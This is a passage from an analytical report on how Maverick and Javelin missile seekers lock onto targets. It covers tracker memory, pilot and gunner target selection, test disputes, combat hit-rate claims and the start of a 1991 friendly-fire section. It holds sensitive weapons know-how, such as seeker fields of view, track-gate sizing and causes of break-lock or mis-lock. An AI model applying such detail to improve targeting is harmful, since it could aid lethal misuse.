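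The last three may have been working as designed. The specification allowed an error of one milliradian, or one foot per thousand feet of distance, which is about 29 feet at this range. The buildings were about 40 feet tall, so a missile aimed at the middle had 20 feet to spare above or below. Some pilots in the August exercise didn't know about this limit and thought area track was the better mode for large targets. In that exercise, all eight hits on buildings came in centroid mode, and both area-track launches missed.

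Like Walleye's scores, these cases include both failures of the lock and other failures. A missile that hits the wrong building because of a pilot's mistake has still followed its lock perfectly, and Hammer 21 did the same until its last moments. Hammer 22 had the right target but lost it, and better tracking would have helped only in that case.

### What the seeker stores

Between images, a centroid tracker stores the position and size of a gate and a rule for setting the threshold. An edge tracker stores a gate and a threshold for brightness jumps, and a correlation tracker stores a patch of brightness values. None of this information describes a tank, so an engineer who could read the trackers' memory in Hammer 21 and Hammer 22 in mid-flight should find the same kinds of numbers in both and be unable to tell from them which missile was following the fire.

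Tracking also needs less detail than identification. Chauhan and colleagues say that a tracker can easily follow an object crossed by four lines in each field (half of a full television picture), or eight lines in the full picture. Eight lines make four pairs of light and dark lines, and by a standard rule they cite, a person needs six pairs for an even chance of identifying the object. A seeker can therefore hold a solid lock on an object the operator can't yet identify.

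Engineers who worked on these systems treated finding a target and following one as separate problems. The preface to US Army Missile Command's *Workshop on Imaging Trackers and Autonomous Acquisition* describes lock-on after launch as a goal nobody had yet reached and predicts that it would revolutionise warfare.

Classical trackers arguably do have categories, if crude ones, because their limits favour some kinds of object. The typical tracker that Chauhan and colleagues describe needs an object that has at least 5 per cent contrast, measures at least six pixels by three and fills no more than 80 per cent of the view. An infrared seeker set to follow hot objects also needs the target to be warmer than its surroundings. Together these limits favour warm, compact objects that stand apart from their background, and on a battlefield many such objects are vehicles. Designers presumably had vehicles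 in mind when they set the limits. On this view, software trained to recognise tanks differs only in having a finer category.

The objection is partly right, but these limits describe a tank very poorly. They determine what the tracker can follow, which includes a fire but not a tank that has cooled to the temperature of the ground. The tracker has no test that could reject the fire as the wrong kind of object. Patches have a similar weakness. A stored patch shows one particular tank from one side, but a second tank of the same model, parked at the same angle, could match it almost as well. Ahmed's tracker, which had no concept of a bird, moved to another bird in this way.

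Where the tracker applies its limits matters more. While it is locked on, a classical seeker applies them to the spot a person marked and the small area around it, rather than searching the whole scene for everything warm and compact enough to attack. After a break-lock, a recapture routine like the AGM-65D's has to look for something to follow, and if it accepts the nearest hot object of about the right size, it has used those crude limits to pick an object that nobody marked. Schafer Corporation mentions that routine but does not give its rule for accepting an object. A reviewer would therefore need to know how far and how long such a routine searches, and what it accepts, even for a seeker with no learned software.

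## Locking a Maverick from the cockpit, and its record in war

A Maverick's tracker follows whatever is under the crosshairs when the pilot commands the lock. The pilot often finds the target first by eye or with another sensor, and must then place the crosshairs on the right object on a small cockpit screen while flying towards people who may be shooting.

### From search to launch

The General Accounting Office, which audited government programmes for the US Congress, described the steps for launching an infrared Maverick in a review of the missile (GAO, 1983). The pilot flies to a set starting point, finds the target area, transfers the target to the missile's display, picks it out there, locks on and launches. To find the area, the pilot turns the aircraft until the aiming mark in the gunsight lies over the target's probable position.

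The U.S. Air Force fact sheet *AGM-65 Maverick* describes how a pilot fires the television-guided AGM-65B. A protective cover comes off the missile's nose automatically, the camera starts, and its picture appears on a cockpit screen. The pilot selects a target, centres the crosshairs on it, locks on and launches.

A pilot can move the crosshairs by steering the aircraft or by turning the seeker on its gimbal with a hand control. SimHQ's *Mavericks, Rockets, and the Gun* recommends turning the seeker because it is quicker. The guide is for flight simulator players, so it is weak evidence about a real cockpit, although its author appears to have flown real attack aircraft. The guide warns that either kind of seeker may lock onto the wrong object, and that the television seeker is especially likely to lock onto a nearby patch of strong contrast. Pilots apparently called the shrubs they locked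 by mistake "tactical bushes". The missile won't correct such an error after launch, so the pilot has to check what is under the crosshairs before firing and, if it is the wrong object, break the lock and try again.

The aircraft flies fairly straight while the pilot does this, which makes it easier to hit. GAO therefore treats the time from levelling the wings to locking on as a matter of survival. Tactical Air Command, which ran the Air Force's fighter and attack squadrons, had its own figure for how long a pilot could safely take from levelling the wings to launching. In the Air Force's main operational test of the infrared missile, in 1981 and 1982, the evaluators told pilots to fly as if air defences were present but did not simulate any, so the pilots had less reason to cut short their look at the picture than they would have had in a war.

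After launch the pilot can turn away or attack something else. An aircraft can carry up to six Mavericks, and each needs its own lock. In one test, an F-16 pilot launched two on a single pass and both hit, but the first launch swung the aircraft enough that the pilot had to find the second target again.

### What changed between the models

The six versions in the table are the Air Force's television and infrared models, which differ in what the crew sees and can choose. The Air Force and Navy also used other versions.

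| Model | Seeker | Warhead | Difference for the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGM-65A | Television | 125 lb | First production model; small picture |
| AGM-65B | Television | 125 lb | Magnified picture |
| AGM-65D | Imaging infrared | 125 lb | Works at night; wide and narrow views |
| AGM-65G | Imaging infrared | 300 lb | Added tracking of large targets |
| AGM-65H | Newer television camera | 125 lb | Better contrast and range; daylight only |
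| AGM-65K | Newer television camera | 300 lb | The H's camera with the heavy warhead |

The AGM-65A's small picture forced pilots to fly closer to the target than the missile's range required. According to *Raytheon (Hughes) AGM-65 Maverick*, the AGM-65B's optics doubled the resolution, so a pilot could lock onto a smaller or more distant target. The infrared AGM-65D had almost twice the lock-on range of the AGM-65A.

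The AGM-65D's camera covers three degrees, and the pilot can narrow this to one and a half degrees for more detail. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Many Battles of Maverick* (1983) calls published estimates of five to six miles reasonable for the missile's effective range against a tank. At five miles, the wide view covers about 420 metres of ground and the narrow view about 210. A seven-metre tank seen from the side fills a sixtieth of the width of the wide view and a thirtieth of the narrow one. The pilot can use the wide view to find the right group of vehicles and the narrow view to pick out one of them.

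An infrared seeker can lock onto an object hotter or colder than its surroundings. A tank that has just been driven may look bright against cool grass, and a parked one may look dark against sand in the sun. The crew has to know which to expect. Pilots in the operational test said they needed a forecast of this, but the forecasts of the temperature difference between target and background were poor. One Air Force source quoted by GAO found that weather and recent use changed a tank's heat picture more than the type of vehicle did. A pilot who has learned what a tank looks like one evening may therefore not recognise the same tank the next morning.

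The AGM-65G let the pilot choose between centroid mode, which follows a whole object, and area track, which holds a marked spot on a building or other large structure. In area track, the pilot has more control over the aim point and relies less on the software to find the object's edges.

The Air Force returned to television in the AGM-65H and AGM-65K because desert heat had filled the infrared picture with clutter in the 1991 Gulf War. Pilots in the operational test had already thought that the television missile did better than the infrared one in the desert by day, and in January 1983 Tactical Air Command recommended television for hot, dry, cluttered ground. The newer camera uses a charge-coupled device, the kind of electronic sensor found in early digital cameras. According to Air Combat Command's *AGM-65 Maverick* (2022), it sees better through haze, shows more contrast, allows identification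 at longer range and can hold a centroid track on very small targets. The camera can't replace the infrared seeker at night, so the Air Force kept both.

### Handing a target to the missile

Looking for a tank through the missile's three-degree view is slow, so crews usually find the target with something else first. The test aircraft used four aids. Pave Tack was a pod with an infrared camera. Pave Penny detected the spot of a laser that someone else was shining on the target. The APR-38, on the F-4G, located enemy radars by their signals, and an inertial navigation system gave steering directions to a known place. In a handover, the aircraft passes a direction from the aid to the missile, whose camera turns that way. The pilot then has to find the same object in the missile's picture.

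A handover works only if the aid and the missile are aligned. Ground crews or aircrews align them before the flight, which is called boresighting. During the test, aircrews did this before take-off with the protective covers off the missiles' noses. The Air Force's test centre warned that crews could not boresight with the covers on, and that the resulting errors could put the target outside the missile's view.

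At five miles, an alignment error of one degree moves the centre of the missile's picture by about 140 metres. The target would still appear in the wide view but not in the narrow one, which reaches only 105 metres to each side. The pilot would see an empty picture and know that something was wrong. A smaller error could be worse, because the pilot could see the wrong vehicle where the target should be. If tanks and trucks stand 50 metres apart in a column, an error of a little over a third of a degree would put the missile's crosshairs on the next vehicle along.

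The two pictures can also differ when the alignment is perfect. The F-16 had no aid to point the missile's seeker, so its pilot had to match the view through the canopy with patches of heat on the screen. A tree line that is obvious to the eye may hardly show in infrared, and a warm patch of road may look like an object.

GAO also found practical faults in the links. The Pave Tack's controls, and inconsistencies in how the missile's field of view was selected, overloaded crews and forced them to use workarounds. On the F-4G, the APR-38 erased the directions it had given the missile whenever the pilot moved the seeker by hand, which pilots normally do to refine a handover. On a daytime launch meant to test Pave Tack, the pod wasn't working, and the crew launched without it.

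The test centre rated the missile's combination with Pave Tack and the F-4G's sensor satisfactory despite two faults, because both looked correctable. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in March 1983 that testing had proved the missile compatible with these aids, but the Air Force had not yet resolved either fault when GAO reported that May. The aids helped crews find the target area from further away but improved lock-on range by less, which the test centre blamed on poor forecasts of the range at which a lock would be possible.

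### Hot rocks, cannon fire and the infrared tests

The arguments over pods were part of a larger dispute about the infrared Maverick. In 1980 the Air Force raised its planned purchase from 31,113 missiles to 60,697, and by December 1982 the estimated cost had reached $5.8 billion. The Washington Post called the programme a "Fiasco in Weaponsland". Critics said that the pilot saw only bright spots on the screen, that searching with the narrow view was like looking through a drinking straw, and that the missile homed in on things that weren't targets. The Los Angeles Times' *Maverick Makes Perfect Score* reports the critics' claim that rocks heated by the midday sun had easily drawn missiles off target in earlier tests.

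Lieutenant General Lawrence Skantze, who was in charge of research and development on the Air Staff, acknowledged that cannon fire and hot rocks could fool the infrared trackers of the mid- to late 1970s. But he said the critics were describing an old missile. After tests at Fort Polk in Louisiana in 1977 and in Europe in 1978, the developers had replaced the analogue tracker with a digital one. The Defense Department made the same objection to GAO's first report, from June 1982, which relied largely on data from those tests.

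The Air Force's best evidence was a series of 26 live launches between December 1980 and August 1982, of which 20 hit. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, only two of the six failures involved guidance. Bad solder joints caused two more, a grounded signal caused another, and a coding error caused the last. The magazine, which belongs to the Air Force Association, a group that supports the service, also reported that the Air Force had a correction for every technical problem. GAO, however, found that nobody could establish the exact cause of one failure in July 1982, because that missile had sent back no data.

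Twenty of the 26 launches hit, a rate of 77 per cent, but with so few launches the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 89 per cent. The manufacturer, Hughes Aircraft, also often took missiles back for repairs during the test, and 14 of the 15 missiles in the operational test needed corrective maintenance at least once. Officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense told GAO that this made the missile's performance very hard to judge.

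More importantly, a live launch tests only whether the missile follows the lock, because it begins after the pilot has chosen something to lock onto. The critics were also asking whether the pilot could find a tank to lock onto. Most of the evidence on that came from captive-carry flights, in which the missile stays on the aircraft while the pilot searches, locks on and simulates a launch. The operational test had 48 of these missions, not counting special tests, and the evaluators recorded whether each simulated launch was against a "valid" target, usually a vehicle standing in for a Soviet one.

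Alton Keel, an assistant secretary of the Air Force, told Congress that the missile had shown a 60 to 80 per cent probability of acquiring a valid target. The magazine reports this figure as a point in the missile's favour. The public figure doesn't show whether Keel meant the share of simulated launches, which was one of the measures the evaluators used, or the share of all passes, and the difference matters a great deal for judging control over targets. If he meant launches, 20 to 40 per cent of them were against something other than a valid target. If he meant all passes, some of the remainder were passes that the pilot abandoned because no target could be found, which wastes a flight but attacks nothing.

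The public version of GAO's 1983 report omits most of the numbers as classified, but it shows that the overall rate of acquiring valid targets rose between the Fort Polk and European tests, then fell in the operational test, after the change to a digital tracker. Harder conditions may explain some of the fall, since the Air Force said it made the tests more realistic over time. But the result weakens the argument that the newer missile had resolved the critics' objections, because a better tracker doesn't help a pilot tell a tank from something else before locking on.

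One of the weaker results came from attacks on a mock fuel depot. The depot had two empty earth enclosures, a third containing a large bladder of aviation fuel, and 192 oil drums. Only the bladder and the drums counted as valid targets. A single pilot in an F-111F flew all of these missions after being briefed on the exact locations. Even so, GAO places them in the lowest of three bands for launching against a valid target, along with three of the other nine combinations of aircraft and mission.

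According to the Air Force, pilots easily distinguished armoured vehicles from other vehicles, and burning wrecks and oil barrels on the range did not confuse them. GAO objected that the pilots knew the ground too well, because they had trained in the same areas and might make as many as fifteen passes on one mission. The Air Force answered that pilots in a war would also fly repeatedly over the same ground, after detailed briefings. This answer is reasonable for a long campaign on a stable front, but less so for a pilot sent somewhere new. The planners of the next test accepted part of GAO's objection. They separated the training and testing areas where possible, and allowed only two valid passes on each mission, from directions at least 90 degrees apart.

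The two sides also disagreed about break-lock. The magazine called it a problem that the Air Force had since fixed, and the missile did pass its overall standard in the operational test. But the evaluators had changed the definition. In Europe, a break-lock had counted whenever the gate drifted off the target without the pilot's action. In the operational test, the evaluators excluded losses that they attributed to the test set-up, such as those caused by an aircraft imitating the missile's flight badly. Excluding them was sensible, but it made the new rate impossible to compare with the old one. GAO also reported that every attempt during the test to fix one unintended cause of break-lock, which the public text does not identify, had failed.

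The Air Force dealt with that cause partly by narrowing the missile's intended use. In January 1983 Tactical Air Command rewrote its plans for attacks near friendly troops so that crews would avoid using the infrared Maverick in the situations concerned. GAO wrote that "respecification has generally caused the problem to disappear". The claims about weather also shrank. In a 1976 planning document, the missile was to be a complete day, night and adverse-weather system. By March 1982 the wording was "limited adverse weather", and by 1983 it was "reduced visibility", which Tactical Air Command explained as haze, camouflage, drab ground or flying into a setting sun. Engineers had tried to measure the seeker's bad-weather performance from a tower, but gave up after three months of poor data.

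Colonel Thomas Ferguson, the programme's director, responded to the charge that pilots couldn't find the right target. He said intelligence officers would tell the pilot where the enemy's armour was, and the pilot would fly there and look through the missile's seeker. If the vehicles were in the sort of formation the pilot expected, Ferguson said, "he can assume that's his target". He called it a critical assumption that the area would be full of targets, as everyone expected in a Soviet invasion of Germany.

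On this account, the pilot uses the picture mainly to confirm what he learned in a briefing. The magazine conceded that no existing device could tell an enemy tank from a friendly one at a useful distance, and concluded that target selection was the pilot's responsibility. Major Nick Nicolai, who flew many of the tests, said that he also looked at where tanks were pointing and how they were positioned relative to one another. These clues are sensible in a war with a clear front line, but they rely on knowledge of the battle that the seeker doesn't supply.

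In early 1985 Hughes announced 11 direct hits in 11 launches over seven days, by day and by night, against targets that included moving tanks. This is good evidence that the tracker had improved, but the test programme included other launches, and a company spokesman said that the overall success rate was classified. The Air Force seems to have been right that critics were judging the tracker by old data, though hot objects still drew two AGM-65Ds away from their target tanks in the Utah tests of 1998. The criticism about finding valid targets was harder to answer, and the Air Force relied mainly on assumptions about the war it expected to fight.

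### A hundred launches, then five thousand

The television Maverick had seen little combat when this dispute was at its height. Air & Space Forces Magazine counted 100 combat launches by 1983, most of them by Israel, with 87 direct hits. It compared this record with a study that gave an unguided bomb less than a 4 per cent chance of hitting a tank. The magazine also counted five near misses that disabled tanks. It described them as deliberate but did not explain how a crew could make the missile narrowly miss the target it was locked on.

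The count doesn't separate launches in Vietnam from those in Israel's war of October 1973. American crews first used Maverick in Vietnam, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AGM-65 Maverick*, but they can't have fired many there, because the first production missiles arrived in August 1972 and the ceasefire came the following January. Iran's F-4s also fired Mavericks in the war with Iraq that began in 1980. The magazine doesn't mention those launches, so its count of a hundred probably includes only American and Israeli ones. There are no reliable figures for the Iranian launches.

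In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces launched far more Mavericks, over 5,000 in all, mainly from A-10s and mainly at armoured targets. *Raytheon (Hughes) AGM-65 Maverick* gives a reported hit rate of 80 to 90 per cent for the Air Force's television and infrared models, and about 60 per cent for the few laser-guided ones that the Marines fired.

*Operation Desert Storm* (GAO, 1997) gives good reason to treat that range with caution. It compared claims about the air campaign with the records that commanders used during the war. The Defense Department, the Air Force and the main contractor had reported an 80 per cent hit rate for bombs from the F-117 stealth aircraft, but GAO found support for only 41 to 60 per cent. GAO's summary singles out the F-117, the Tomahawk cruise missile and laser-guided bombs for overstated or unverifiable claims. Maverick isn't on that list, and the evaluation gives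 no corrected rate to replace the 80 to 90 per cent.

GAO compared reported F-117 hits with video from the aircraft, and some recordings didn't support the reports or even contradicted them. The F-117 had to keep a laser on the target until the bomb landed, so its camera was usually still pointing there at impact. A similar check on Maverick would need a recording of the impact, but a Maverick pilot can turn away at launch, and an ordinary Maverick sends no picture back. Unless the pilot stayed to watch or another crew saw the impact, a claimed Maverick hit rested on weaker evidence than the F-117 claims that GAO had discounted.

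The 1991 rate is also higher than the infrared models' later hit rates against small targets on test ranges, which Schafer put at 71 per cent for the AGM-65D and 56 per cent for the AGM-65G in centroid mode. The two sets of figures cover different targets and conditions, and combat pilots may have launched only when they had a very good lock. If a pilot gave up on a cluttered picture without launching, the attempt didn't count as a miss. Even so, it would be surprising if the same missiles were really more accurate in battle than on a range.

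The Air Force's supporters disputed GAO's work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* attacked the 1996 summary of the study for suggesting that stealthy aircraft and guided weapons had done no better than older, cheaper ones. GAO acknowledged that the performance of some advanced systems might have been unprecedented. But that dispute is about whether guided weapons were worth their cost, and a missile could be far better than an unguided bomb and still hit less often than its users claimed.

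For the question of who chose the target, the pilots' accounts matter more than the hit rate, which doesn't separate working tanks from trucks, wrecks or the friendly vehicles that Mavericks struck in Desert Storm. Pilots told GAO that cloud, rain, fog, smoke and even high humidity seriously affected their infrared, television and laser systems. According to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm Air War*, they also could not always distinguish tanks from trucks, or intact vehicles from ones already destroyed. These accounts cover the whole air campaign, not only Maverick, but they describe the judgement a Maverick pilot has to make before locking on.

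## Javelin: the launch unit, the track gates and the lock

A Maverick pilot sometimes had to tell a tank from a truck through the missile's own camera. A Javelin gunner identifies the target through a separate, sharper sight and needs the missile's picture only to lock on. The gunner also sets the size of the track gate by hand, so the quality of the lock depends more on the person.

### Replacing the Dragon

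The original version of the Army's Dragon missile had a range of only about 1,000 metres, and its gunner had to hold the sight on the tank for up to 11 seconds. The first attempt at a replacement, called Rattler, began in 1979 and ended within months because the prototype was too heavy. *Critical Technology Events in the Development of the Stinger and Javelin Missile* (Lyons, Long and Chait, 2006) traces Javelin to Tankbreaker, a programme that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began in 1981. The study, written for the National Defense University, relies mainly on interviews with people who developed the missile, so it probably favours the winning developers' view.

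DARPA wanted a fire-and-forget missile that weighed less than 35 pounds, had a range of 2,000 metres and could strike a tank's roof, where the armour is thinnest. Hughes Aircraft and Texas Instruments won the design competition, both with imaging infrared seekers. The funding covered work on the seekers and some captive flights, but not a complete missile.

In 1986 the Army began a new competition and gave three companies contracts worth $30 million each to prove their guidance systems. Ford Aerospace proposed a laser beam-rider, a missile that stays inside a laser beam pointed at the target. Hughes proposed a fibre-optic link between gunner and missile, and Texas Instruments kept to imaging infrared. A joint venture of Texas Instruments and Martin Marietta won with a missile very similar to Texas Instruments' Tankbreaker design.

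Lyons and colleagues don't give the selection board's reasons for rejecting the other two designs. The beam-rider's weakness is fairly clear, because someone has to keep the beam on the tank until impact, and the same exposure made Dragon dangerous to use. The fibre-optic design is harder to dismiss, because a fibre can carry the missile's picture back to a gunner behind cover, who can then correct a bad lock. But the gunner stays busy until impact, and the missile has to unwind a long fibre without breaking it. Fire-and-forget had been a requirement since Tankbreaker, and the Army probably judged the later designs by the same standard. Gunners could also see further with the Texas Instruments launch unit than with its competitors, and better through smoke.

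The fibre-optic design is relevant to arguments about human control because it could have let a person watch and correct the shot until it hit, much as crews did with the later Walleyes. The Army had paid for work on that design but bought Javelin, which left the gunner free to take cover after firing.

### Two pictures in one eyepiece

The launch unit's original night sight used a single column of 240 heat detectors that swept across the scene, while the missile's seeker has a fixed square of 64 by 64. Lyons and colleagues explain that the gunner needs the sight's finer picture to tell friend from foe.

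At two kilometres, the seeker's one-degree view is about 35 metres wide, so each of the 64 pixels across it covers about 55 centimetres. The original sight's narrow view is about two degrees high. If its 240 detectors span that height, each covers about 29 centimetres at the same range. A tank 2.4 metres high then fills about four rows in the seeker's picture and eight in the sight's.

Even this coarse seeker was very hard to build. Texas Instruments made enough detector arrays to win the competition, but only between 0.5 and 2 per cent of its production met the full standard. By 1991–92 the problem threatened to double the cost of development and end the programme. A research centre belonging to Hughes, which had lost the competition, provided the solution. It had developed an array that stored the electrical charge in the chip behind the detector, and factories could make this design much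 more reliably.

A gunner has to find the same tank again after switching from the sight to the seeker. The Department of the Army's *Javelin* (2013), a manual for gunners and their leaders, describes lines in the sight's wide view that outline the area the narrow view will show, and lines in the narrow view that outline the area the seeker will show. If the gunner keeps the tank inside the lines, it should appear in the next view.

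The handover from the launch unit to the seeker is simpler than the one from an aircraft's sensors to a Maverick, because the launch unit clamps directly to the missile's tube. If two tanks are 50 metres apart at a range of two kilometres, the gunner would have to point almost a degree off for the wrong tank to appear alone in the seeker's view. The risk of locking onto the wrong vehicle is greater when vehicles are parked close together, because two or three can appear in the view at once.

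The corners of the track gate flash while the seeker is running without a lock. When the gunner commands a lock, crosshairs appear, and the corners and crosshairs stop flashing once the tracker has locked on. The reference page *FGM-148 Javelin* describes one trigger pull that establishes the lock, followed by launch after a short delay. According to the manual, however, one trigger locks the seeker and another fires the missile, so the gunner can examine a completed lock and reject it, or go back to the sharper sight for another look.

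The improved Block 1 launch unit can also output the pictures from the sight and the seeker through a video port. The Army added the port, which is off by default, so that instructors could see what a trainee saw. A recording from it could also show an investigator which object a gunner had locked onto, evidence that is otherwise lost when the missile hits.

### What the gate tells the tracker

The gate marks which pixels belong to the target. According to the manual, gunners should fit it closely around the tank's hull, leaving out the gun barrel and, when the tank is side-on, the turret. If the gate is too large or too small, they should break the lock, resize the gate and lock on again. The manual gives no reason for these instructions, but the small number of pixels may explain them.

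A hull seven metres long and one and a half metres high, seen from the side at two kilometres, fills about 13 pixels by 3, or 39 in all. A gate that is one pixel too wide on every side measures 15 by 5, or 75 pixels, so almost half of the stored patch shows the ground around the tank. With a margin of two pixels, the ground takes up two-thirds of the patch. When the tank drives off, the ground stays in place, and the best match in the next image may be where the tank used to be. Ahmed's tracker lost the car it was following in a similar way, after scenery had filled most of its template.

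A gate that is too small causes a different problem. If it covers only five pixels by three in the middle of an evenly warm hull, the patch inside it has almost no pattern and looks much like a patch two pixels to the left. The tracker can then slide along the hull while its match score hardly changes. A slide of two pixels is only about a metre at this distance, but the error can build up over hundreds of images. The AGM-65G Maverick also went wrong because of a small gate, though in that case the software had set the size.

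The advice about the barrel and turret probably has a similar basis. A barrel sticks out beyond the hull, so a rectangle that includes it also includes a lot of empty ground. A turret can turn while the hull stays still, which changes the pattern the tracker matches.

A tank dug in so that only its top metre shows fills about two rows of pixels at two kilometres, and the manual warns that the gunner can make only limited adjustments to the gate in such cases. For a target partly hidden by smoke or dust, it advises trying to include the whole object in the gate. At some times of day, a vehicle and the ground behind it reach the same temperature, and the seeker can't distinguish them however well the gunner sets the gate.

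The manual also covers gates for bunkers and hovering helicopters. For a bunker, the gunner frames the opening that the defenders fire through. The same tracker can follow a tank, a helicopter and a bunker opening, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on a description of a tank.

### Minutes, not seconds

The manual gives these times for the main stages of an engagement:

| Stage | Time |
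|---|---|
| Night sight cools down | 2.5 to 3.5 minutes |
| Seeker starts and shows its picture | 10 to 14 seconds |
| Seeker's battery and coolant last | 4 minutes |
| Missile flies 2,000 metres | About 14 seconds |

One passage in the manual gives the night sight's cooling time as 2.5 to 3.5 seconds. This is almost certainly a misprint for minutes, the unit used in three other passages. Lyons and colleagues also report that Texas Instruments designed the cooler to finish cooling in 2.5 minutes.

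A vehicle driving at 30 kilometres an hour moves 83 to 117 metres while the seeker starts and about another 117 metres during the missile's flight. The total is 200 to 233 metres, not counting the distance it covers while the gunner sets the gate. In a town, a vehicle crossing a street may be visible for only 10 to 15 seconds. According to the manual, the gunner may not manage to lock on and fire in that time.

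The four-minute limit puts less pressure on the gunner to fire than it might seem, because the battery and coolant come in a single-use unit on the outside of the launch tube. A gunner who starts the seeker and then has doubts about the target uses up that unit but keeps the missile.

The night sight's slow start has a more serious effect on target selection. For urgent targets in daylight, the manual describes a faster method that skips the night sight. The gunner starts the seeker before taking up a firing position, finds the vehicle by looking over the top of the launch unit, and then tries to find it directly in the seeker's picture. If this fails, the gunner can use the day sight, which magnifies four times.

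With this method, the gunner may have to recognise the target with the naked eye. This is reasonable for a tank 200 metres away in good light, but much less reliable at two kilometres, where the seeker's coarse picture could be the only magnified view the gunner has before firing. The method is only for emergencies, but because of it a reviewer can't assume that every Javelin gunner has studied the target through the better sight.

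### From the side of the tank to its roof

The gunner locks onto a tank seen from the ground, but on the steep flight path the missile arrives from above. If it is still at its peak height of about 160 metres when it is 500 metres from the tank, its camera looks down at about 18 degrees. At the same height and 200 metres away, the angle would be almost 40 degrees. The picture changes from the tank's side to its roof and engine deck, and the background changes from whatever stood behind the tank to the ground underneath it.

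The flatter path climbs to only about 60 metres, an angle of about seven degrees at 500 metres. The view changes much less, so tracking is probably easier, but the missile strikes thicker armour.

The tank also becomes too large for the seeker's view as the missile approaches. Seen side-on from two kilometres, a seven-metre tank fills a fifth of the view's width. If the view stays one degree wide throughout the flight, the tank fills the whole width at 400 metres, just under three seconds before impact at the missile's average speed of about 143 metres a second. From then on, both ends of the tank no longer fit in the view at once, so the tracker has to follow something within the tank's outline.

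A patch stored at launch would soon be useless under these conditions. Lyons and colleagues describe a tracker that compares the marked region with each new image, using the picture itself, its geometry and its movement, and updates the reference after every frame. This is broadly correlation tracking with constant updating, so it can drift. Matthews and colleagues tested going back to the first template to correct drift, but that would be harder for Javelin because the first template shows the tank's side, while the missile's steep path leaves it looking at the roof. Lyons and colleagues report that engineers at the Army's Redstone Arsenal assessed the tracker independently and that the developers refined it on many captive flights, but they don't say how it limits drift.

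In the last phase of flight, the tracker also selects the point on the target where the missile should hit, which Lyons and colleagues call the "sweet spot". The gunner has already chosen the vehicle, and this selection doesn't let the missile switch to another. The tracker needs some rule for choosing the point, but the study doesn't give it. A simple rule could be to aim at the middle of the tracked shape. A rule based on finding a turret or an engine deck would require a partial description of a tank, which would weaken the claim that a classical tracker contains no such description.

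Before Javelin's electronics allow the warhead to explode on impact, they check the missile's condition, including whether it still has a lock. This should stop some missiles that have lost their targets from exploding. The check can't help when the missile registers a normal track on the wrong object or spot, as the Maverick Hammer 22 did.

### Newer launch units and missiles

Most of the changes since 1996 have improved what the gunner can see. The Block 1 launch unit raised the night sight's highest optical magnification from nine to twelve times, and the manual gives it a range of 2,500 metres instead of 2,000. It also has an electronic zoom that doubles the picture's size, presumably by enlarging the existing pixels without adding detail.

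A lighter launch unit took longer than its makers had expected. *Lightweight Javelin launchers begin LRIP, missile manufacturing to ramp up by 2026* (Wasserbly, 2022) reported that qualification testing could be complete by mid-2023. The Army received its first batch in May 2026, according to *US Army receives first lightweight Javelin launchers* (Army Times, 2026), which describes the unit as 30 per cent smaller and 25 per cent lighter than those in use.

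Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that the manufacturer, RTX (formerly Raytheon), says the new unit doubles the range at which soldiers can detect and recognise targets. The claim is about what a person can see in the picture; software that recognises vehicles for the gunner would be a separate addition. If the claim proves true in use, the unit should help with the weakest part of the process, identifying the object before locking onto it.

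But the Army also intends the new unit to extend Javelin's range from 2.5 to 4 kilometres. At the same average speed, a missile would take about 28 seconds to fly 4 kilometres, and a vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour would travel about 233 metres in that time. A gunner firing at full range would get a better look at the target first, but the missile would fly for twice as long as on a two-kilometre shot, and nobody could stop it during the flight.

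The missile is changing more slowly. *Javelin ATGM goes light* (Hughes, 2015) described a planned G-model with a seeker that works without cooling. This would remove the gas supply and let the gunner lock on sooner, though the battery would still limit the time available. Hughes reported that the G-model would enter service by the end of that decade. In its report for the 2025 fiscal year, the Pentagon's office for operational testing still listed the missile as under development, with a new seeker, guidance electronics, battery unit and launch tube (DOT&E, *Javelin*).

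The guidance electronics control where the seeker looks and how the missile steers, so a reviewer who has studied the older missile can't assume that the G-model will track in the same way. According to DOT&E, the new launch unit will work with older missiles and the G-model will work with the Block 1 unit. Soldiers could therefore fire missiles with different trackers from the same launch unit, in much the same way, so a reviewer can't tell from the launch unit how a missile tracks.

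The Army expects to keep buying Javelins for a long time. In June 2026 it asked manufacturers whether they could support production from fiscal year 2027 to 2036, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army wants to keep buying Javelin missiles for 10 more years* (2026).

### Iraq and Ukraine

Javelin first saw combat in Iraq in 2003. Lyons and colleagues report, from a single interview, that American forces fired more than 1,000 there, but they don't say how many hit. The best-known action was at Debecka Pass in northern Iraq, where accounts credit a small Special Forces unit with using Javelins to destroy two tanks, eight armoured personnel carriers and four trucks. This shows that a few soldiers on foot could stop an armoured attack, but we can't estimate a hit rate from it, since people retell battles like this because they went well.

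In Iraq and Afghanistan, soldiers mostly fired Javelins at weapon crews, buildings and light vehicles instead of tanks. The Army later adopted the F-model, whose warhead throws out more fragments and is more effective against people. Production began in 2020.

The manufacturer claimed about 5,000 successful engagements by 2019. Readers can infer little about reliability from that figure without the number of failures or a definition of success.

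The most specific figure for Ukraine, attributed to the Pentagon, is that 100 of the first 112 Javelins fired after the 2022 invasion hit their targets. That would be 89 per cent, an excellent result in combat. But those 112 missiles were fewer than 2 per cent of the about 7,000 that the United States had supplied by April 2022. The count also depends on reports from units in heavy fighting, and crews may well have been quicker to report hits than misses.

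Ukrainian officials also spoke of using up to 500 missiles a day in the early fighting. At that rate, the American supply of 7,000 would have lasted two weeks, so 500 can't be the average daily use of that supply. It may reflect brief peaks, or what the army wanted to have available. Defence Blog credits Javelin with destroying hundreds of Russian tanks. This is plausible given how many missiles Ukraine received, but it is hard to confirm that a Javelin destroyed any particular tank, because Ukrainian forces also used artillery, mines and other anti-tank missiles.

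A Javelin gunner is better placed to report the result than a Maverick pilot who has turned away, because the launch unit stays behind after the missile leaves and the gunner can watch the impact through it. But to watch, the gunner has to stay where the enemy may have seen the launch, and avoiding that was a main reason for choosing fire-and-forget. As with Maverick, the combat figures don't show how many missiles hit the wrong vehicle.

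## Friendly vehicles hit by Mavericks in 1991

Inquiries into friendly-fire deaths sometimes show which vehicle a missile hit and why. In the 1991 Gulf War, American A-10 pilots hit vehicles on their own side with three Mavericks. One missile killed seven US Marines on 29 January near Khafji, a Saudi town close to the Kuwaiti border. The other two killed nine British soldiers in southern Iraq on 26 February.

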